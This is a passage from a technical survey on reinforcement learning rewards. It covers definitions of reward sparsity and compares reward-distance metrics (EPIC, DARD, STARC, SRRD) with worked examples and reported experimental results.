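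| LSTM | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.26 → 0.18 | 0.06 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.07 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.55 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.02 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.58 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.44 → 0.31 | 0.02 → 0.34 | 0.00 → 0.31 |
| No memory | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Without a bonus, RetNet had a success rate of 0.16 with the sparse reward, 0.75 with the aligned reward and 0.07 with the distractor, which Malegaonkar and colleagues designed to be as dense as the aligned reward. They conclude that the effect of a reward depends on what the agent is rewarded for, not how often.

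The two dense rewards also differ in size. Each aligned bonus is 128 times as large as a distractor bonus, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of a reward's content from the effect of its size. Making the bonuses equal would have spoiled the test in another way, because with γ = 0.995, collecting 0.1 per step forever gives a discounted return of 20, and the agent would do better to ignore the goal. But size can't explain why the distractor reward did worse than the sparse reward, because the distractor only added tiny bonuses to the sparse reward.

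The penalty had an even stronger effect. It also makes non-zero rewards more frequent, and it leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. Yet without a bonus, no agent reached the goal in 20 million steps. The agents learned to wander among safe tiles until time ran out. With either bonus, they first reached the goal within about 10,000 steps in the runs the paper lists, even though NovelD's bonus per step was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty.

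The bonuses did not always help. With the aligned reward, E3B lowered the average success rate of the five networks with memory from 0.486 to 0.386. The network without memory also did worse with E3B under the sparse reward, since exploring doesn't help an agent that can't remember what it finds. A follow-up with only two seeds suggests that E3B changes what agents do more than what they remember. E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 0.17 to 0.62, but information about the path was hardly any easier to extract from the network's memory.

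MemoryS13 is one of two other tasks that show how far these results generalise. The agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object, so guessing succeeds half the time. Three of the five networks with memory stayed at that level without a bonus and rose above 0.9 with E3B. The distractor did little harm: Mamba-2 fell from 0.86 to 0.74, with large differences between seeds, and the other four changed by at most 0.03. The penalty did not stop learning either. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a state where the agent can avoid the penalty forever, but this explanation seems incomplete because the task has an action that incurs no penalty.

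TinyReproduce is the cleanest test of density. The agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order, and the run ends at the first mistake. The dense reward gives 0.1 for each correct symbol, while the sparse one gives the same total at the end of the run. Without a bonus, the two rewards led to success rates within 0.02 of each other for every architecture. However, the reward is never delayed by more than about ten steps, so this is weak evidence about long delays.

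### Structural and potential sparsity

The sparse rewards in these tasks look alike if we only count how often the agent is rewarded, but the bonuses had very different effects. Malegaonkar and colleagues therefore propose two other definitions of sparsity. Both use reward machines, but define events by what the agent observes, because it can't see the full state.

A reward is structurally sparse if a machine can account for the rewards while forgetting something that matters for the task. More exactly, a machine encodes a reward if it gives every policy the same expected return as the environment does. It is perfect if its state x and the latest observation o predict the next step as well as the whole history does:

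P(next observation, reward | history, action) = P(next observation, reward | o, x, action)

A reward is structurally dense if at least one machine encodes it and all machines that encode it are perfect. Otherwise it is structurally sparse.

For example, a MysteryPath might have a single choice between left and right, where one side is a trap that sends the agent back to choose again and the other leads to the goal. A machine with one state can encode the reward by giving 1 whenever the agent reaches the goal, but it is not perfect because it doesn't record which side the agent has tried. Going left is certain to fail if the agent has already fallen on the left, and certain to succeed if it has fallen on the right. The reward is therefore structurally sparse. In TinyReproduce, by contrast, a machine has to store the symbols to reward the right answers, so both of its rewards are structurally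 dense.

Structural sparsity depends on the observations as well as the reward, because a perfect machine also has to predict observations. In MemoryS13, many places in the corridor look the same, so the original task counts as structurally sparse even though its reward depends on the object the agent has to remember. To avoid this, the paper classifies a simplified version without the corridor.

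Potential sparsity concerns whether the next reward is enough to choose an action. Take a greedy policy that always picks the action with the highest expected next reward and breaks ties at random. The reward is potentially sparse if adding some potential shaping would give a greedy policy with a higher true return, and potentially dense otherwise. The definition is only informative for structurally dense rewards, because a machine that forgets too much may not register the greedy policy's mistakes. For structurally dense rewards, potentially dense means that the greedy policy is already optimal, since shaping with the optimal return would otherwise improve it. (The effective horizon extends this idea to agents that have to look more than one step ahead.)

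In the simplified MemoryS13, only one of the four actions at the start reveals the object, and none of them gives an immediate reward. The greedy policy therefore looks at the object a quarter of the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 0.54, compared with 0.81 for the optimal policy, so the reward is potentially sparse.

We can also apply the definition to the corridor, where the agent sees its state and all four rewards are structurally dense.

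| Reward | Non-zero share of the ten rows | Greedy policy from state 0 | Potentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 10% | Moves at random until it reaches state 3 | sparse |
| Left-end | 10% | Presses left forever, which is optimal | dense |
| Progress-only | 40% | Walks right and earns 3.44, although going back and forth can earn 6.16 | sparse |
| Shaped | 90% | Walks right, which is optimal | dense |

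Sparse and Left-end have the same non-zero share but fall on opposite sides, and so do the two denser rewards.

Potential sparsity doesn't determine how hard a reward is to learn from, either. In TinyReproduce with the reward given at the end, a greedy agent deliberately chooses wrong symbols. After three correct symbols, a wrong one ends the run and gives a reward of 0.3 immediately, while a correct one gives nothing yet. This reward is therefore potentially sparse, while the version that rewards each symbol is potentially dense. The trained agents did equally well with both because they learned to take later rewards into account.

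### Reporting a density figure

The share of rewards that are non-zero describes how often an agent receives feedback, if the report also states the distribution the share was measured over and any constant in the reward. It doesn't show whether the feedback helps the agent choose better actions, or whether the best policy is the one the designer wanted.

For learning, the time to first reward under the agent's initial policy is often more useful, because an agent with no bonus or other guidance has nothing to learn from until then. But this measure can mislead if the first reward doesn't help the agent learn the task. In MysteryPath with the penalty, agents received non-zero rewards as soon as they stepped off the path, and they learned from those rewards to stop looking for the goal. The expected time to the first success would have been a better indicator of how hard the task was to learn.

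## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Sparse and Left-end are equally complex by most of the measures so far, but they reward opposite ends of the corridor. To measure how much two reward functions differ, we have to compare them directly.

The usual way to compare a learned reward with the true one is to train a policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true one. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and point out that a good reward can fail the test because the learning algorithm performed badly, while a bad reward can pass because its errors concern situations the policy never reached. Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), computes the distance between two reward functions directly, without training a policy. EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and can be zero between two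 different rewards.

### How EPIC works

EPIC has three steps:

1. Canonicalise both rewards, which removes potential shaping.
2. Draw transitions from a coverage distribution.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on those transitions, and convert it into the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2).

The canonical form of a reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

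Here S and S′ are two states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over all three. The formula removes the effect of shaping. Raising the potential of state s by 1 lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1 and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The γR(s′, A, S′) term cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

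The smallest useful example has two states, A and B, and rewards that depend only on the two states of a transition. Let γ be 0.5 and let all distributions be uniform. The first reward pays 1 for moving from A to B. Its average is 0.5 for transitions out of A, 0 for transitions out of B, and 0.25 overall. The canonical value for staying in A is therefore

0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.375

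The table lists the other values. The shaped version uses the potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2, and the second reward is 1 for staying in B.

| Transition | First reward | First reward, shaped | Canonical form of both | Second reward | Its canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |
| A → B | 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B → A | 0 | −2 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.625 |
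| B → B | 0 | −1 | −0.125 | 1 | 0.625 |

Both canonical columns have a mean of zero, so the correlation is the sum of their products divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

ρ = −0.0625 / √(0.3125 × 0.8125) = −0.124

The distance is √(1.124/2) = 0.75. A distance of 0 means that the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, 1 means that they are exact opposites, and uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. The two rewards here are slightly further apart than uncorrelated ones, although each has only one non-zero entry.

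In larger environments, researchers estimate the averages from samples. On a task where a point moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training a policy for each reward would have taken over four hours.

Gleave and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. One correlates the returns of whole runs. Shaping can distort this correlation without limit when runs start in different states, and on the same task the method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. The other uses gradient descent to search for the closest pair of equivalent rewards. It gave a distance of 0.58 between the same two rewards because the search did not find the best potential, and it took over eight hours. But for a simulated hopping robot, correlating returns gave a smaller distance from running forwards to a forward backflip than to a backward one, a difference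 that EPIC missed. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflip reward.

### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem about EPIC limits regret. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for the rewards R_A and R_B. An agent that follows π_B loses at most this much return, by the standard of R_A:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the reward. K is a number such that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If either policy makes a transition to which the coverage distribution gives zero probability, no such K exists and the theorem does not apply.

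Unlike the rollout method, the theorem holds for any dynamics, but its bound is loose. In the corridor, with equal weight on the ten rows of the table, K is 10 and the factor 16K/(1 − γ) is 1,600. No policy can lose more than 0.729 under Sparse, so the bound is informative only when the distance is around a thousandth or less. In practice, the theorem mainly shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

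Gleave and colleagues tested how well larger distances predict greater regret in PointMaze, where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on the true rewards, one from preferences between short clips, and two from an expert's behaviour by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They also designed a reward, Mirage, to fool their own method. It is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

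They took the coverage distribution from a policy that acts at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two. Then they trained policies on each reward and scored them with the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Each distance is measured from the true reward and multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
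|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance separates good from bad under all three distributions, in both the original and the changed maze. For Mirage, it fails under two of them. With transitions from the random policy, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any learned reward is, and with transitions from the expert, it is indistinguishable from the true reward. Yet a policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as the worst in the table. The random policy rarely reaches the trap and the expert has no reason to go there, so these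 two distributions give the trap almost no weight. The mixture gets around the wall and then strays into the trap often enough to raise the distance to 397.

### Choosing the coverage distribution

Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers all plausible transitions and few impossible ones. Covering more transitions guards against traps like Mirage, but it spreads the probability more thinly, which raises K and loosens the bound. They also tried deliberately bad choices, such as pairing random states or confining the agent to a small region without the goal, and the order of the rewards changed under only one of these. This is reassuring for errors spread over many transitions, as the errors of learned rewards often are, but less so for an error in one place. The mixture exposed Mirage only because it happened to cover the transitions where Mirage's error lies.

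The canonical form depends on a distribution over states and actions as well. Adding λ to the reward for one transition, from x to x′ with action u, shifts the correction that EPIC applies by up to

λ × (1 + γp(x)) × p(u) × p(x′)

where p is the probability of drawing that state or action. In the two-state example, adding 1 to the reward for moving from A to B shifts it by (1 + 0.25) × 0.5 = 0.625. If a distribution concentrates on a few states, an error in one reward can therefore spread to many canonical values. Skalse and colleagues add that the distribution for canonicalising and the one for the correlation have to match for some of EPIC's theoretical results to hold, although Gleave and colleagues allow them to differ.

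### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it uses the rewards for transitions between any two states, including transitions that no action can produce. This makes it valid for all dynamics. But a learned reward function has not been trained on these impossible transitions, so the rewards it assigns them are close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

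Their distance, DARD, replaces the random states with states that the agent could reach. It needs a model of the dynamics, which can itself be learned. From this model it draws a state S′ that could follow s and a state S″ that could follow s′:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Shaping still cancels, and the last step is again to compute the Pearson distance. Only the final term can involve impossible moves, because S″ follows s′ and may not be reachable from S′. But S′ and S″ are both near s and s′, so these moves are at least short.

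Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in a simulation where an agent must avoid bouncing balls, and in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. The table gives distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000 and computed on transitions from random behaviour. The "Feasible only" reward equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones.

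| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Feasible only | 0 | 642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing balls | Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Feasible only | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

In the bouncing balls environment, EPIC rates a well-learned reward as almost unrelated to the true one. In Reacher, it ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the regression model on impossible transitions, its EPIC distance in Reacher fell from 182 to 27.3, which supports their explanation. DARD ranks the learned rewards correctly in both environments, but in Reacher their distances differ by only 13.8, even though one reward produces a policy that works and the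 other produces one that loses more than half of the return.

DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny time steps and its reward changes smoothly. DARD subtracts the rewards of nearby transitions, which in these cases leaves little except noise. It also assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same after deployment.

Skalse and colleagues have theoretical objections to DARD too. Its canonicalisation can produce a reward that is not a shaped version of the original, so it might rank policies differently, and nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. They also describe a loop of three states in which both actions always lead to the next state, so the agent's choices make no difference. Two rewards that are zero for every possible move but differ for impossible ones still have a positive DARD distance there.

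### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed for one fixed environment. STARC removes all three kinds of change that preserve the ordering of policies there:

1. Canonicalise the reward with a linear function c that removes shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, using some norm n, which removes scaling. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
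3. Measure the distance between the two results with a metric m.

One choice for c is the baseline-policy form from the discussion of equivalence classes. For a fixed policy π whose expected return from state s is V(s), it is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics. With the ordinary Euclidean norm for n and m, the distance runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart.

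We can compare EPIC and STARC by measuring how far several rewards are from Sparse. For the EPIC column, we apply the rewards' formulas to every pair of states, canonicalise with uniform distributions, and correlate over the ten rows of the corridor table. The STARC columns use "always left" and "always right" as the baseline policy. The formula "s = 4" gives a reward of 1 for every step that starts in the goal, and "s" gives a reward equal to the number of the current state.

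| Reward | EPIC distance from Sparse (maximum 1) | STARC, baseline left (maximum 2) | STARC, baseline right (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s = 4 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Progress-only | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| Left-end | 0.74 | 1.96 | 1.57 |

In the corridor, "s = 4" ranks all policies in the same order as Sparse, and both STARC distances between them are zero. The EPIC distance is 0.48 because the two rewards would differ if the agent could leave state 4. Sparse would then reward the agent for leaving and coming back, while "s = 4" would reward it for staying. EPIC also puts "s" and Progress-only at nearly the same distance from Sparse, although the best policy for "s" walks to the goal and the best policy for Progress-only never reaches it. Someone who knows the dynamics would want a distance that separates these two, as STARC does.

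Progress-only is further from Sparse than Left-end in one STARC column and closer in the other. Both columns are legitimate under the theory of STARC.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by two properties. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under the rewards R₁ and R₂. The distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

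J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the return under R₁ that an agent loses when it uses R₂ to choose π₂ over π₁. The bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so a sound distance limits the loss as a fraction of that difference. Unlike Gleave and colleagues' theorem, the condition covers all pairs of policies. This is more realistic, because training seldom reaches an optimum.

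A distance is complete if, for some constant L above zero, there are always two policies for which the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A small distance guarantees low regret if the distance is sound, and is necessary for low regret if the distance is complete.

Every STARC metric is sound and complete. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so no distance can improve on a STARC metric by more than a constant factor. Constant factors can still change which of two rewards is closer to a third, as they did when Progress-only and Left-end were compared with Sparse. The best policy for either one earns nothing under Sparse, so both have the maximum worst-case loss, and it means little which one a metric places closer to Sparse.

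EPIC is not sound in this sense, because its bound is a multiple of ‖R₁‖₂, which can be enormous when very little return is at stake. One example is Sparse, which here rewards only the step from state 3 to state 4, and its negative, with 1,000 added to both for the impossible jump from state 0 to state 3. If the coverage distribution is uniform over all pairs of states, the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance is about 0.001. Yet in the corridor each reward's best policy is the other's worst. Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds for this pair, but its bound is far larger than anything the agent could lose.

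EPIC is not complete either, because some pairs of reward functions rank policies the same way under any dynamics but have a positive EPIC distance. One example is the earlier pair in which both functions reward a single action and differ only in which outcome gets 1 and which gets 0.5.

How much these criticisms matter depends on the use. EPIC has the harder task of covering every environment with the same states and actions. Someone who will deploy an agent under different, unknown dynamics may prefer EPIC's caution about "s = 4". If the new dynamics are known, one can compute STARC with them instead.

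### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that, like them, uses Euclidean norms. Replacing those norms with sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

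The choice of norms mattered even more for the other canonical forms. With norms based on the largest single difference, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052. STARC's canonical form did better than EPIC's for 40 of 42 combinations of norm and metric. These environments are random, and EPIC and DARD used uniform coverage distributions throughout, so the test doesn't show how they would do with well-chosen ones.

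In large environments, one has to estimate the STARC distance from samples, which can introduce large errors. Skalse and colleagues compared five hand-written rewards in Reacher. A shaped version of the true reward is at distance 0 from it, but they estimated 0.90. They estimated 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

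The order is as expected, and they conclude that the method is still useful for ranking rewards. They attribute the errors to a sum of absolute values, in which noise can only add to the total. This explains why the first estimate is too high, but not why the last one is below 2, the true distance between a reward and its negative. A simpler explanation for both errors is that independent noise in two canonical rewards makes them look less related, which pulls every estimate towards 1.41. An estimated distance of 0.9 might then mean that two rewards are equivalent, and the only way to find out is to include a pair whose distance is already known.

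### When the data cover few transitions

The definitions of EPIC, DARD and STARC assume that one can ask for the reward of any transition they need. Sometimes there is only a log of transitions and their rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, studied this situation. (Their "transition sparsity" concerns missing data and has nothing to do with sparse rewards.)

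In EPIC, the averages in the canonical form run over transitions from s and s′ to every other state. If most of those transitions are missing from the log, the averages are wrong, and part of the shaping stays in the canonical reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states, one action and a reward of 1 everywhere, to which they add shaping from random potentials. With a complete log, EPIC always gave a chosen transition the same canonical value. With about a third of the transitions missing, the standard deviation of that value over 1,000 trials was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

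Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), calculates averages over states that actually follow one another in the log:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ is the set of states that follow s′, and S₂ is the set of states that follow s and do not end the run. S₃ contains all the starting states in the log, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂. The first three averages serve the same purpose as those in EPIC, but the potentials of S₁ to S₄ remain because these four sets can differ. The other four averages cancel those potentials. They also introduce potentials of S₅ and S₆, which cancel each other.

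Only the last two averages need transitions that the log may well lack. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the shaping left in the canonical reward, relative to an upper limit on that reward. If the log contains nearly all of the other transitions, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. These are worst cases, so they don't prove that SRRD is better on every log. SRRD also takes longer to compute than EPIC.

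In the first experiment, the researchers drew separate logs from a reward and from a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was zero. They used two 20 by 20 grids, one with moving obstacles, and between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy. The SRRD distance approached zero with fewer transitions than the DARD distance, which generally needed fewer than the EPIC distance. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the logs contained less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, no matter how many runs the researchers used. EPIC then did little better than using no canonicalisation, while the SRRD distance still indicated that the rewards were similar.

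The second experiment used the distances to identify agents. For each agent, the researchers computed several rewards, mostly by inverse reinforcement learning from separate sets of its runs. A classifier then labelled each new reward with the agent whose known rewards were nearest. The experiment covered four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases, and more accurate than DARD, also significantly, in 24. With the game's own score as the reward in StarCraft II, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time and EPIC 67.4%. With the shaped hand-written rewards for the hospital records, SRRD was right 59.2% of the time and EPIC 56.5%.

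This second result is weaker evidence about regret than the first, because two agents can be easy to tell apart even when mistaking one's reward for the other's would cause little regret. Nyanhongo and colleagues also leave STARC out of the experiments, arguing that computing a baseline policy's returns takes too much work for a method meant to avoid training. However, STARC needs those returns for only one fixed policy, and computing them is easier than finding a good policy for each reward.

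### Rewards from language models

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, considers these distances particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards, because they then don't require training a policy. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used EPIC to measure the distance between the true reward and the reward from a vision-language model, a large pretrained model that processes images and text. Fine-tuning substantially lowered the distance in every environment. EPIC ignores shaping and scale, so this suggests that fine-tuning improved the reward itself rather than only making it easier to learn from.

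*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to compare reward code written by a language model with each benchmark's hand-written reward, on transitions from a competent policy. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three of the methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four locomotion and reaching tasks, the averages were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

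Repeated revision did not reduce the distance between the rewards. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. The distance also did not predict how well the trained policies scored. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, though it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on individual tasks.

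Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the PointMaze result. The distances in PointMaze ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, while those for the language model's rewards were mostly in a narrow band, where other factors can easily outweigh differences in distance. The policies also had a limited number of training steps, so the benchmark score depended on how easy each reward was to learn from, which can differ even between rewards at distance zero.

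EPIC in its usual form is hard to apply to reward models that score text. It would pair random states, such as half of a recipe followed by a clause from a contract, and the model's score for such a text would mean little. But these models often give one score to a complete answer, which allows a simpler method. If the prompt is the starting state and the run ends after the answer, potential shaping can only add a constant to all the scores for the same prompt. We can remove that constant by subtracting each prompt's average score.

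For example, suppose one model scores two answers to a first prompt 5 and 7, and two answers to a second prompt 1 and 3. Another model scores the same answers 7 and 5, then 3 and 1. The raw scores have a correlation of 0.6 and a Pearson distance of 0.45, because both models give higher scores on the first prompt. After we subtract each model's average score for each prompt, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, which is right because the models rank the two answers to each prompt in opposite orders.

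A single distance would still not show which kinds of answers two reward models score differently. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that future distances for language-model rewards should account separately for criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning.

### Complexity to within a tolerance

A distance compares two rewards and doesn't say whether either is simple. But it can improve a measure of complexity by saying which differences are small enough to ignore. The papers on EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD don't define such a measure, but we can construct one from any distance D and any measure of complexity K:

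K_ε(R) = the lowest K(R′) among all rewards R′ with D(R, R′) ≤ ε

The complexity of R to within ε is the complexity of the simplest reward function within distance ε of R. This is a form of lossy compression. With ε = 0 and a STARC metric, it is the complexity of the simplest reward function that ranks policies in the same order as R. This complexity never increases as ε grows.

A learned reward has many decimal places, and writing them all out can take more bits than the rest of the description. A tolerance shortens the description because we need only enough digits to get within ε of the reward. The corridor's rewards have four free numbers after we remove all equivalences, so halving ε adds about four bits for a reward with no pattern that would shorten its description.

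For rewards with a pattern, the reduction can be larger. In the earlier formula language, the formula "s = 4", which is equivalent to Sparse, takes 15 bits. The reward "s" takes 5 bits and is 0.15 from Sparse by the STARC metric with "always left" as the baseline. A tolerance of 0.15 therefore reduces the complexity of Sparse from 15 bits to 5, and the best policy stays the same. Similarly, "−s" takes 10 bits and is 0.27 from Left-end, whose formula takes 25.

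The tolerance ε has to be well below the distance between unrelated rewards. In these STARC metrics, the zero reward is at distance 1 from every nontrivial reward, so at ε = 1 every reward counts as being as simple as the zero reward. In EPIC the limit is 0.71, because for any two rewards Q and R whose canonical forms vary, either Q or −Q is within 0.71 of R. At that tolerance, one very simple reward and its negative are enough to approximate all the others.

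A sound distance also relates the tolerance ε to behaviour. If R′ is within ε of R, an agent that optimises R′ loses at most a fraction U × ε of the range of returns under R. Choosing ε this way requires a value for U, but the theorem guarantees only that one exists. If R is slow to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with a faster stand-in within ε of R. By the triangle inequality, each learned reward's distance to the stand-in is then within ε of its distance to R. The simplest reward within ε of R could serve as the stand-in.

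Finding the simplest reward means searching over many rewards, and EPIC is fast enough for this. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) describes a related search. A robot first learned a range of skills without any task, along with a reward for each skill. Given the reward for a new task, the method then chose the skill whose reward was closest to it in EPIC distance. In a block-pushing task, the chosen skill earned 80.2 without further training, compared with 74.3 for a skill chosen by trying ten in the environment and 51.5 for a random one. Computing K_ε would instead mean fixing the distance and searching for the least complex reward.

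The main danger is that the search will drop important parts of the reward that have little effect under the coverage distribution. Suppose that a driving reward has canonical values with a standard deviation of 1, apart from a penalty of 100 for a crash. If one transition in a million is a crash, the penalty adds only 0.01 to a variance of 1. Removing it gives a correlation of 0.995 and an EPIC distance of 0.05. With ε = 0.05, the simplest reward would therefore have no crash penalty. If one transition in a hundred is a crash, removing the same penalty gives a distance of 0.67. The meaning of the tolerance therefore depends on the coverage distribution, which has to give enough weight to the rare events that matter.

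## Predicting how hard a reward is to learn from

Even a simple reward function can be hard to learn from, because the difficulty also depends on the dynamics. For example, suppose a corridor has states numbered 0 to 20, with a reward of 1 for arriving in state 20. An agent that starts in state 0 and moves left or right at random needs 20 × 21 = 420 steps on average to get there. If every left move instead returns the agent to state 0, it has to move right 20 times in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2 random steps on average, or about 2.1 million. Both versions of the corridor have the same reward function and the same best policy, so any measure of the reward function alone gives them the same value.

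Some measures that include the dynamics also give both corridors the same value. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) distinguishes the difficulty of visiting all the states from the difficulty of working out which action is best. A standard measure of the first is the diameter, the number of steps on the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. If we exclude routes that start at the goal, which the agent can't leave, the diameter is 20 in both corridors.

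Measures of the second kind of difficulty use suboptimality gaps, which are the long-run losses from single mistakes. Small gaps make a task harder because the agent needs more data to notice them. With γ = 0.9, moving left in state 19 loses 0.19 in the first corridor and 0.88 in the second, where it makes the agent start again. Every gap in the second corridor is at least as large as in the first, so the second is easier by this measure.

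The difficulty also depends on how the agent explores. An agent that remembers what it has tried, and tries each left move once before going on, needs 59 steps in the first corridor and 230 in the second. But the most common algorithms explore mostly at random.

### The effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that predicts how well reinforcement learning algorithms that use neural networks perform. They studied PPO, which adjusts a policy directly to make good actions more likely, and DQN, which estimates the return that follows each action. To compare theory with practice, they built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games, and 33 small grid worlds. They limited runs to between 10 and 200 steps so that a program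 could list every state and calculate exact returns.

They found that in 104 of the 155 environments, it is optimal to always choose the action that would have the highest expected return if the agent acted at random from then on. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

This suggested a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP):

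1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the run ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then repeat the process from the next state.

With A actions and runs of T steps, GORP needs T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience. The effective horizon H combines k and m into one number:

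H = the lowest value of k + log_A m for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time

GORP then needs T² × A^H steps. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward and H is close to T.

For example, suppose runs in the second corridor end after 20 steps. The table compares the original reward with one that gives 1 for every step to the right. The figures are approximate and apply when k = 1 and GORP breaks ties at random.

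| Reward | Random runs per action (m) | Effective horizon | Steps of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 240,000 | 19 | 190 million |
| 1 for every step right | 18 | 5 | 14,000 |

(With this time limit, the first corridor is just as hard, because a single step left puts the goal out of reach.)

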